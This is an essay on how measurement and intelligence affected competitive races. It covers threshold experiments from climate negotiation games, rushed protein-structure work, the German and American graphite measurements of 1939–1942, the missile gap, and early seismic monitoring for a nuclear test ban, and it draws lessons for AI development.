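In the AI race game, risk rose smoothly with each Unsafe choice. Some dangers instead begin at a threshold, and economists have studied these mainly with climate change in mind. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15, partly out of a separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips.

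Before contributing, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal amount, neither of which was binding. Eight of the ten groups with a known threshold of 150 chips reached it, and in each of the two that failed, a single student had given much less than promised. All ten groups that knew the threshold but faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20 also reached it.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The ten groups contributed only 77 chips on average, and all of them suffered the loss. The same happened to ten more groups who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss. Contributing 200 chips would have guaranteed that a group avoided the loss. Not counting the separate €20, each member of that group would have ended with €10, while each member of a group that contributed nothing would have ended €4 down.

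In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked how far the uncertainty had to shrink before groups cooperated again. They reused their results for a tipping point of 150 and for a range of 100–200, and tested three ranges in between with another 300 students.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Average group contribution | Groups with any chance of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
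|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 1 of 10 | 18% |

Groups cooperated when they knew the threshold to within about 3% (a range of 145–155), but not when they knew it only to within about 7% (140–160). With the narrower range, four groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had between a 30% and an 80% chance of avoiding it. With the wider range, no group reached even the lowest possible threshold.

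Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a break in that place. Suppose the others have contributed enough to bring the group into the range of possible thresholds. One more expensive chip costs a player €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so the player gains by buying it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75 and the player would rather leave it to someone else. The widest range at which the chip pays for itself is

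$$\text{widest range} = \frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

where *X* is the loss to each player, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* the return to each player from any chip.

In the formula, the required precision depends on the size of the loss and the price of an expensive chip, so evaluators of AI couldn't adopt a fixed percentage as a target. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, players should cooperate across a range of up to about 32 chips, wide enough for 135–165. If an expensive chip cost €0.60, the limit would be about 27 chips, wide enough for 140–160. Making precautions cheaper could therefore partly substitute for measuring more precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test these variations.

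They also warned that early signs of a threshold may arrive too late to act on. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when better information arrives partway through. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play for ten rounds in groups of six, trying to build a fund that would save 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the fund needed $120, while others knew only that it needed between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups given the range learned, without advance notice, that it had narrowed.

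Narrowing the threshold's possible range to $84–156 made no reliable difference. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised contributions in the second half well above those of groups that received no news. The average chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42% to 61%, compared with 90% for groups that knew the threshold all along. With ten groups in each condition, that rise could easily be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–132 range contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, though the average group was about $2 per person short.

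Hurlstone and colleagues describe both their narrow range and Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 as 10% uncertainty, but their own range extends 10% to either side of the middle and Barrett and Dannenberg's only about 3%. Hurlstone's groups also did much better under wide uncertainty than the Magdeburg students, who almost never had any chance of success. Repeated play may have helped, but so did a threshold that could be as low as $0, because a group that contributed $101 already had a 42% chance of success. In Magdeburg, the first 100 chips did not raise the chance of success.

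### Races among structural biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each shape on objective measures of quality, such as resolution, which reflects how fine a detail the experiment captured. The archive also shows whether several teams were working on the same protein.

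The scientists usually can't see how far their rivals have got. A team that keeps working improves its result but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush their work on the most important proteins and do it worst.

The researchers couldn't assign competition at random, so they estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting how many citations its finished structure would receive. They based the prediction on facts a researcher would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but these structures were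 about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain why their structures are of poorer quality. Adjusting for complexity barely changed the results, but nobody can measure every source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to work out a wide variety of protein shapes and make later discoveries easier. Scientists in these groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell more steeply with a protein's potential among the scientists who were racing than among these groups. If difficulty explained the decline, it should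 have been equally steep in both.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, the genomics comparison and the survey are good evidence that competition itself lowers quality.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

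Scientists rushed even though losing was far from ruinous. Another paper, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals. The 2023 version found that they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

The structural genomics groups, which were doing publicly funded basic research, did more careful work on important proteins than their racing colleagues. This supports paying evaluators whose careers don't depend on being first, but the study gives no evidence that the groups' care slowed anyone else down. The racing scientists did less careful work even though the archive would score it on measures they couldn't manipulate. The scores didn't remove the incentive to rush, presumably because most of the credit still went to whoever published first,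 though quality might have been worse without them.

### Size, location and position

Knowing the size of a harm changed little in two of these settings. Players in the AI race were as reckless at a 90% risk as at 60%, and the Magdeburg students cooperated whether or not they knew exactly how much they would lose by failing. But the uncertain loss still averaged €15, and the students never learned that it was much larger than they had thought. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a larger loss should make cooperation easier. It is therefore too early to conclude that measuring the size of a hazard is pointless, especially given the 64% at the lowest risk in the AI race. Learning that a risk is 60% instead of 10% may well have more effect than learning that it is 90% instead of 60%.

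Knowing where harm begins mattered far more, but only in games where nobody gained by being first. The students in those games also shared the harm equally and could exchange pledges. In the AI race game, only one player could win the prize, only that player risked harm, and the players couldn't talk to each other. Two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race past a threshold that both know, so the experiments don't show that locating a danger would be enough to make AI companies hold back. They do suggest that agreements to hold back will be weak if companies don't know where the danger begins, because most students broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain.

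Competition outweighed care in both races, but the only evidence that a competitor's exact position matters is the fragile result from the AI race. Structural biologists hurried because they expected to have rivals, even though they didn't know who was ahead. This counts somewhat against the hope, from *Racing to the Precipice*, that competitors stay careful when they don't know how far along their rivals are.

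### From students to companies

The players in these games risked at most the price of a few meals. A company that believed it had a 90% chance of ruin would surely think harder than someone about to lose £1, so the AI race game probably understates how much the size of a danger matters. But a company's prize is far larger too, and an executive who takes a risk may bear only a small part of the loss. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

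Unlike the anonymous online pairs, companies also know each other, deal with each other for years and can hire inspectors, which should make restraint easier. There are also fewer leading AI companies than students in a Magdeburg group, which should help too. States are harder to compare with the people in these experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that governments agreed in 2009 to limit global warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it, much as their students did under uncertainty. But governments had many other reasons to pledge too little.

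The structural biologists are the closest match to AI developers because they are skilled professionals who decide how long to check work they want to release. But they risk producing a low-quality protein structure, which another team can redo for about $120,000. They would probably be less willing to risk a disaster, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI even if its direction does.

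None of these studies combines a prize for coming first with a shared threshold that players know with varying precision, although that is the situation in which a funder hopes measurement will help. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each player at most £7, so paying 340 players at the same rate to test this situation would cost less than £2,400.

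## The atomic bomb and the missile gap, 1939–1961

Between 1939 and 1942, physicists in the United States and Germany measured whether graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies tried to count the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. The physicists wanted to know whether a technology was feasible, and the agencies wanted to know how far a rival had got. People on both projects thought they were in a race that could decide a war. Declassified documents record much of what happened between the measurements and the decisions.

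### What a moderator does

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. These neutrons are fast, but slow ones are far better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that undergoes most of the fission in a chain reaction. As the neutrons slow down, they pass through speeds at which the common form, uranium-238, tends to absorb them without splitting. A moderator is a light material placed between lumps of uranium. Neutrons lose speed by bouncing off its nuclei, so most are already slow when they next meet uranium.

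The multiplication factor, *k*, determines whether the reaction keeps going. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives the example of 100 neutrons that lead to 105 new ones, so *k* is 1.05 and the reaction sustains itself. If they lead to only 99, *k* is 0.99 and the reaction dies out. Because the margin is so small, a moderator that absorbs slightly too many neutrons is useless.

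Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs hardly any, but at the start of the war almost the only source was a plant in Norway that made about 20 litres a year. Factories already made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton, but nobody knew exactly how many neutrons it absorbed.

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as a cross section, the area that the nucleus presents as a target. For carbon, they use millibarns, each equal to 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, estimated in 1939 that carbon's absorption cross section was 3 millibarns. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor could not multiply neutrons if the figure reached 7.8 millibarns.

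### The familiar story about Bothe

In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg built a graphite sphere 110 cm across and put a neutron source in the middle. They measured the diffusion length, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. Heisenberg's estimate implied 61 cm, but they found 36 cm. Bothe concluded that graphite would hardly work as a moderator unless Germany could enrich its uranium.

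*Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments in different countries, gives the usual account of how one bad measurement may have kept Germany from building a working reactor. Bothe measured a diffusion length of about 35 cm in graphite when the correct value was about 50 cm, perhaps because boron and cadmium in his graphite had absorbed neutrons. Heisenberg told an interviewer in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment. Germany turned to heavy water but never had enough of it.

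### What was wrong with the measurement

In *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) reexamined the German project's secret reports and simulated Bothe's sphere on a computer. The figures here come from their March 2025 preprint. The journal EPJ H published the paper that June, with the same main conclusions in its abstract.

The diffusion length depends on how often carbon nuclei deflect neutrons as well as how often they absorb them. Bothe calculated absorption from

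$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the absorption cross section, *N* the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume, $\sigma_s$ the scattering cross section and *L* the diffusion length. He measured *L* himself but had to take $\sigma_s$ from earlier work. He used 4 barns (4,000 millibarns), and Enrico Fermi's group in America used 4.1. The modern simulation gives 4.93. Because $\sigma_s$ is in the denominator, both sides overestimated absorption by roughly a fifth.

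| Graphite | Absorption, wartime value (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, corrected (parts per million, as boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, standard grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, purified for the reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns, close to Heisenberg's estimate. Bothe's value was 7.5, and the Americans' value in 1942 was 4.9.

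Even after the correction, Bothe's graphite absorbed nearly twice as much as the graphite eventually used in the American reactor. Its absorption was also very close to Höcker's limit, but that comparison is only rough because Höcker had used the same faulty scattering value. The main cause was boron, whose nucleus is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon nucleus to absorb a slow neutron. Seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms are therefore enough to more than double the absorption.

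Bothe had looked for impurities by burning 3.6 kg of the graphite and testing the 3.3 g of ash that remained. If impurities in the ash had caused the extra absorption, the ash should have stopped about 25% of the neutrons, but it stopped only 7%. He therefore concluded that the carbon itself was responsible. But much of the boron had escaped as vapour while the graphite burned, through a process that chemists did not fully understand until the 1950s.

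Fermi ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. His ash absorbed less than half as much as he expected from a manufacturer's analysis of the boron. Like Bothe, the manufacturer's physicist thought that little boron could have escaped. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked with Fermi, suspected that most of it had escaped.

In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the Siemens graphite by April 1941 and later put the amount at about seven parts per million. When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with that much boron and a trace of cadmium, its absorption came within 1% of the corrected value from Bothe's experiment. This match is strong evidence that Bothe measured the diffusion length properly. It also makes Heisenberg's explanation very unlikely, because gaps containing just 1% air would have raised the absorption to about 17.7 millibarns.

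The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942. In its report, the army acknowledged that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found, but said that German industry could hardly make purer graphite. By then the army also wanted projects that would produce something useful soon. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was scarce because steelmakers needed it.

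So Germany's graphite was unsuitable, and the army did not reject it simply because of a mistake. But the mistake may still have made a difference. If Bothe had used a scattering value of 4.5 barns, as he did in 1944, and known about the boron Hanle had found, he could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost the same as the American figure. That would have given Germany a reason to look for purer graphite.

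The search would probably have failed. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, but imports stopped in January 1940. A former Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied purer graphite for research. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of heat treatment, which removes metals but leaves the boron. Nobody developed a way to remove boron with chlorine until 1947.

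### What $6,000 bought

In November 1939, a committee appointed by President Roosevelt recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide so that physicists could measure how strongly carbon absorbed neutrons. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 the following February, of which about $3,200 was spent on graphite and cadmium. A big experiment with uranium and graphite would be bound to fail if carbon absorbed many neutrons, but there would be reason to start one immediately if it absorbed very few.

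When the committee met again in April 1940, it made no definite recommendations, because the carbon result was due soon. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then found an absorption of only 3.0 millibarns. This cheap measurement led a group of advisers to recommend, in June, $40,000 for further measurements and about $100,000 worth of uranium and graphite for a larger experiment. Columbia University signed a $40,000 contract in November.

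Fermi's measurement was too low. According to Park and colleagues, the commercial graphite he probably used had an absorption cross-section of about 5.2 millibarns, and they think errors in the design of his experiment caused the low value. The Americans put more money into graphite partly because they believed their graphite was better than it was. George Pegram, who led the work at Columbia, was cautious about what the result proved, and wrote in August 1940 that a chain reaction was "not definitely proven" but even further from being disproven.

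Smyth reports that *k* was still only about 0.87 in the autumn of 1941. That winter, two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which had found that coke from a nearby refinery contained unusually little boron. Speer's new graphite brought *k* to 0.995 in May 1942. The government then commandeered production at National Carbon, a much larger manufacturer. Its workers raised the furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and washed their clothes with boron-free soap. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

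Most of the improvement came from switching to cleaner coke, which cut absorption by about 1.0 millibarn. Further purification cut it by another 0.4. The physicists learned from measurement which impurity to avoid and how close they were to success, but they still needed a refinery that had clean coke.

These measurements steered the two countries towards different reactors. They also sped up the American work, although they affected only part of the bomb project. Reactors produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, while the Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 separated from ordinary uranium. When American officials decided to expand the project in late 1941, they relied on scientific reviews and encouraging reports from Britain, and did not yet know whether *k* could exceed 1.

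### Keeping the result from Germany

In early 1939, Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and in April his group published an estimate that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

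A year later, Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret. By that summer, a committee of American physicists was screening papers on fission for the journals without a government order.

Weart argued that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists would have had a reason to doubt Bothe's conclusion. In light of later work on graphite, secrecy probably helped the Americans less than Weart thought. The Germans could have learned from the figure that their graphite was contaminated, but Hanle told them much the same in 1941, and they still had no good source of purer material.

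Secrecy also made errors harder to correct. The German army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's findings directly.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

American physicists also had to consider whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough energy to make nitrogen in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

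The project continued while the physicists checked the calculation. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument at length in a report in August 1946, a year after the United States used two bombs. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wanted further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

The answer was correct, and the physicists had strong reason to care about it because a disaster would have killed them too. But they were assessing their own project under wartime pressure, and the reassuring answer let it continue. The episode doesn't show whether they would have stopped if the answer had been alarming or had stayed uncertain.

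Germany may be a small piece of evidence on that question. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) lists Heisenberg's inability to rule out igniting the atmosphere among the reasons the Nazi leadership decided against a full bomb project. The other reasons, which were probably enough on their own, were that a bomb would take three or four years and that the war economy could not spare the materials or workers.

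### Counting Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, by an official advisory panel, warned Americans of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off.

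The Army and Navy disagreed with the high estimates, but their view had little influence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had little evidence to check the claim against, because their U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. The flights over the country ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

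In August 1960, after more than a year of failures, a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned usable film to Earth. Over the next year, analysts used the programme's photographs to search likely sites for large missiles. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies sharply lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers in a now-declassified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the President. They estimated that 10 to 25 launchers could fire at the United States and expected no marked increase in the following months.

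Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, as recalling an even lower number. He remembered four operational Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The United States was not behind on either figure. Belfield dates the revised estimate to June 1961, but that is the date of the earlier, higher estimate.

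Corona worked, but it returned its first usable film almost three years after the Gaither Report, and the estimate did not fall for another year. By then, President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, had sped up the programmes for missiles in underground silos and submarines.

### What the United States built afterwards

American officials believed the new estimate. In October 1961, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let the Soviet leadership know that the United States government no longer believed in the gap. The government still kept building missiles. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Air Force had wanted many more Minutemen, and better intelligence may have helped civilian officials refuse, which would have limited the expansion but not reversed it.

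The United States had other reasons to continue. Missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than the early missiles and bombers, so it might have wanted them even without a gap. Belfield also points out, in a discussion of biological weapons, that a large programme creates officials and industries with an interest in its growth. An accurate count of the other side's weapons does not remove that interest.

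In some race models, a leader who learns that it is far ahead takes more care. When the United States learned this, it used the knowledge mainly to reassure its allies and show that Khrushchev was bluffing. Belfield suggests that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev, contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, and prompted the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded. The speech can't have prompted the test, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days earlier. The link to Cuba is more plausible. Once the Americans could count his missiles, Khrushchev could no longer rely on boasts, and putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way to make up for his shortage.

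Counting missiles from satellite photographs did not slow the race in 1961, but it made a limit possible once both governments wanted one. In 1972, the two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and each relied largely on its own satellites to check that the other complied. Neither had needed the other's consent to develop those satellites.

### Racing against a rival who is not racing

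Belfield argues from both cases that a country can start or speed up a race because it is wrong about its rival. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Hitler would get one first, but Germany gave up on a full bomb project in 1942. American officials expanded the missile force because they feared a Soviet expansion that had not happened. He thinks these mistakes brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the stockpiling of missiles by about five years.

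Those numbers are guesses. The bomb would have been harder to pay for in peacetime, as Belfield says, but Britain was also interested in one and knew it might be feasible. The fear of a missile gap can't have started the American missile programme, because the United States was already testing missiles, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report. The fear more plausibly affected how many missiles the country built, and how fast.

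Other cases fit the pattern. In the mid-1950s, the United States credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers and built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers itself. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the type that had caused the alarm. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons and ran an enormous secret programme, although the Americans had destroyed their stocks. In that case, reliable evidence that a rival was keeping an agreement might have been very valuable.

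Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen cases that suited his argument, and he largely agreed. Countries also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield said he meant the essay as a warning and was not claiming that mistaken races are the more common error.

Another reader argued that the atomic scientists were right to act on what they knew, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible, and Belfield also accepts this. If there had been even a 10% chance of a German bomb, waiting for certainty would have been a bad policy. Intelligence is valuable then because it could lower or raise that estimate before the country commits itself.

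The same information seems to have much less effect once a country has committed itself. By late 1944, scientists on the American project were fairly sure that there was no German bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat was the only one who resigned for that reason, and the United States went on to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

Belfield wants governments to check whether a rival is really racing before they start a crash programme in AI. He suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending. These signs could reveal a large project early enough to be useful, much as satellites revealed missile sites. They would reveal less about what a rival's models can do, because two laboratories with similar data centres may be months apart.

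## Seismology and the nuclear test ban, 1958–1996

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a limit on nuclear tests before they knew how to check it, whereas American satellites could count Soviet missiles years before the two countries agreed to limit them. From 1959, the American government paid seismologists, who until then had mostly studied earthquakes, to find out how to detect hidden explosions. This is the clearest case of a government funding a basic science to limit a race.

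The first pressure for a ban came from fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. A ban would also have slowed the arms race, because designers need tests to develop new weapons. Eisenhower and Khrushchev both apparently wanted a ban, but the Americans wanted to agree on a monitoring system first, and Khrushchev suspected that technical talks were a way to delay it.

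### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Explosions in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough sends out only seismic waves, vibrations that travel through the Earth. In September 1957, the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion that kept all its radioactivity below ground. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the explosive energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

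*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) divides the monitoring of nuclear explosions into four steps. First, an instrument must detect a signal above the ground's constant background trembling. Analysts then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event and use their arrival times to locate it. Next, they decide whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. If it was an explosion, they estimate its yield.

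Even the second step is difficult, because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, cited a record from Alaska as proof that instruments had detected Rainier 3,700 km away. But that station recorded many signals of similar size within the same 24 hours.

For the third step, scientists in 1958 relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and the first to reach a distant station. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up in some places and down in others. A downward first motion therefore meant an earthquake. Scientists could use this rule to rule out a bomb, but not to prove that an event was one.

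The first motion of a weak P-wave is easily lost in the background noise in the ground. The American experts wanted to see that motion at five stations before they trusted it, so detecting smaller bombs meant placing stations closer together. The number of stations in a treaty's monitoring network therefore depended on the smallest yield the network was supposed to detect.

### An agreement based on one explosion

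Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that detecting one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts, a number the head of the Soviet delegation rejected. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested a compromise that both sides accepted.

| System | Posts on land | Share of events identified |
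|---|---|---|
| Existing seismic stations, Western estimate | – | 5% at 1 kiloton and above, 50% at 5, 90% at 20 |
| Penney's compromise | 160–170 | 90% at 5 kilotons and above |
| American calculation | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton and above |

Even under Penney's system, inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that nobody could identify. The Soviet experts expected 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. The delegations didn't settle whether these events would trigger inspections automatically or a country could veto an inspection.

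The Western experts refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. At most stations, someone could swap a few wires so that the instruments recorded upward movement as downward, making a bomb look like an earthquake in the records.

All these estimates drew on a single underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. The experts nevertheless agreed that a "workable and effective" system was technically feasible. Eisenhower used their agreement to open treaty negotiations that October, and he also offered to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the two months before the talks.

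### New data and a wider disagreement

The American tests that autumn, known as Hardtack II, included several underground explosions that shook the ground less than expected for their yields. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, a weaker signal from a bomb meant many more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. The first motion was also harder to read. In January 1959, the American negotiators told the Soviet side that Penney's system would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards. The previous summer, the Western experts had thought existing stations could already do that.

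Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, the number had proved to be about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the sensitivity of a monitoring network and the strength of the signal from a bomb. All three errors made a ban look harder to verify. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because by the 1970s seismologists had a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions.

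Experts from both sides met again in Geneva in November 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), used the verbatim records to reconstruct their argument. Much of it concerned how the magnitude of a seismic signal, *M*, depends on the yield of the bomb in kilotons, *Y*. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole step means ten times as much ground movement. From largely the same explosions, the two delegations drew different lines:

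$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y \qquad\qquad M_{\text{Soviet}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

The American line puts a one-kiloton bomb at magnitude 3.65, and the Soviet line puts it at 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such a bomb, compared with 10,000 in the 1958 estimate. The Soviet experts put the number at 3,000. The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the delegations disagreed most about small bombs, which would be easiest to hide.

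The Soviet scientists had left out readings from stations in the "shadow zone", roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosions, where layers deep in the Earth bend the waves away and weaken them. Their objection to these readings therefore had some scientific basis. The Americans kept every reading, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers.

Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found nothing in the records to suggest that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that American officials had told their scientists to stress disagreement. There were so few explosions to study that an honest scientist could defend either position. The Soviet side also had reason to distrust the new measurements, which all came from American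 explosions and American instruments.

### The bomb in the big hole

Physicists at the RAND Corporation had meanwhile worked out how a country might cheat. If it set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the walls would flex and spring back without crushing, and much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Albert Latter, who was one of the main developers of the theory, thought this might make the signal up to 300 times smaller.

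An American panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner examined the idea. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, Berkner (1959) reported its conclusion that a reduction of ten times or more was possible, and that a far larger one was possible in theory. But hiding a seven-kiloton explosion would require a hole of about a million cubic metres, and washing one out of an underground salt deposit would take six months to a year and cost $4 million to $7 million.

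Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a test ban, presented the theory in Geneva together with Latter, who opposed one. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

The question was unfair, because nobody can judge a monitoring system without considering how people would cheat. But a theory of cheating takes much less time to propose than to test. In 1962, American researchers planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, at a cost of $3.2 million. In March 1963, Romney was still telling Congress that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200. By 1965 the researchers had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to dig, which suggests that such cheating would have been difficult even if it didn't have to be secret.

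### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

Berkner's panel had first met in January 1959, to look for ways to improve the Geneva system without adding manned posts. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) noted that the system relied mainly on a single sign, the first motion. The panel suggested four improvements:

- studying surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and arrive after the P-wave;
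- placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions;
- using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10;
- lowering instruments into holes several thousand feet deep.

The panel also thought governments had neglected seismology. Before 1960, seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, plus another $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions.

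The Defense Department began the research programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959 through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA). One part of Vela developed satellites to detect explosions in space. The part for detecting underground explosions, Vela Uniform, started at $10 million in its first fiscal year. By the next year it was spending at a rate of about $66 million a year, and Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, describes it as the country's largest programme of research on the Earth.

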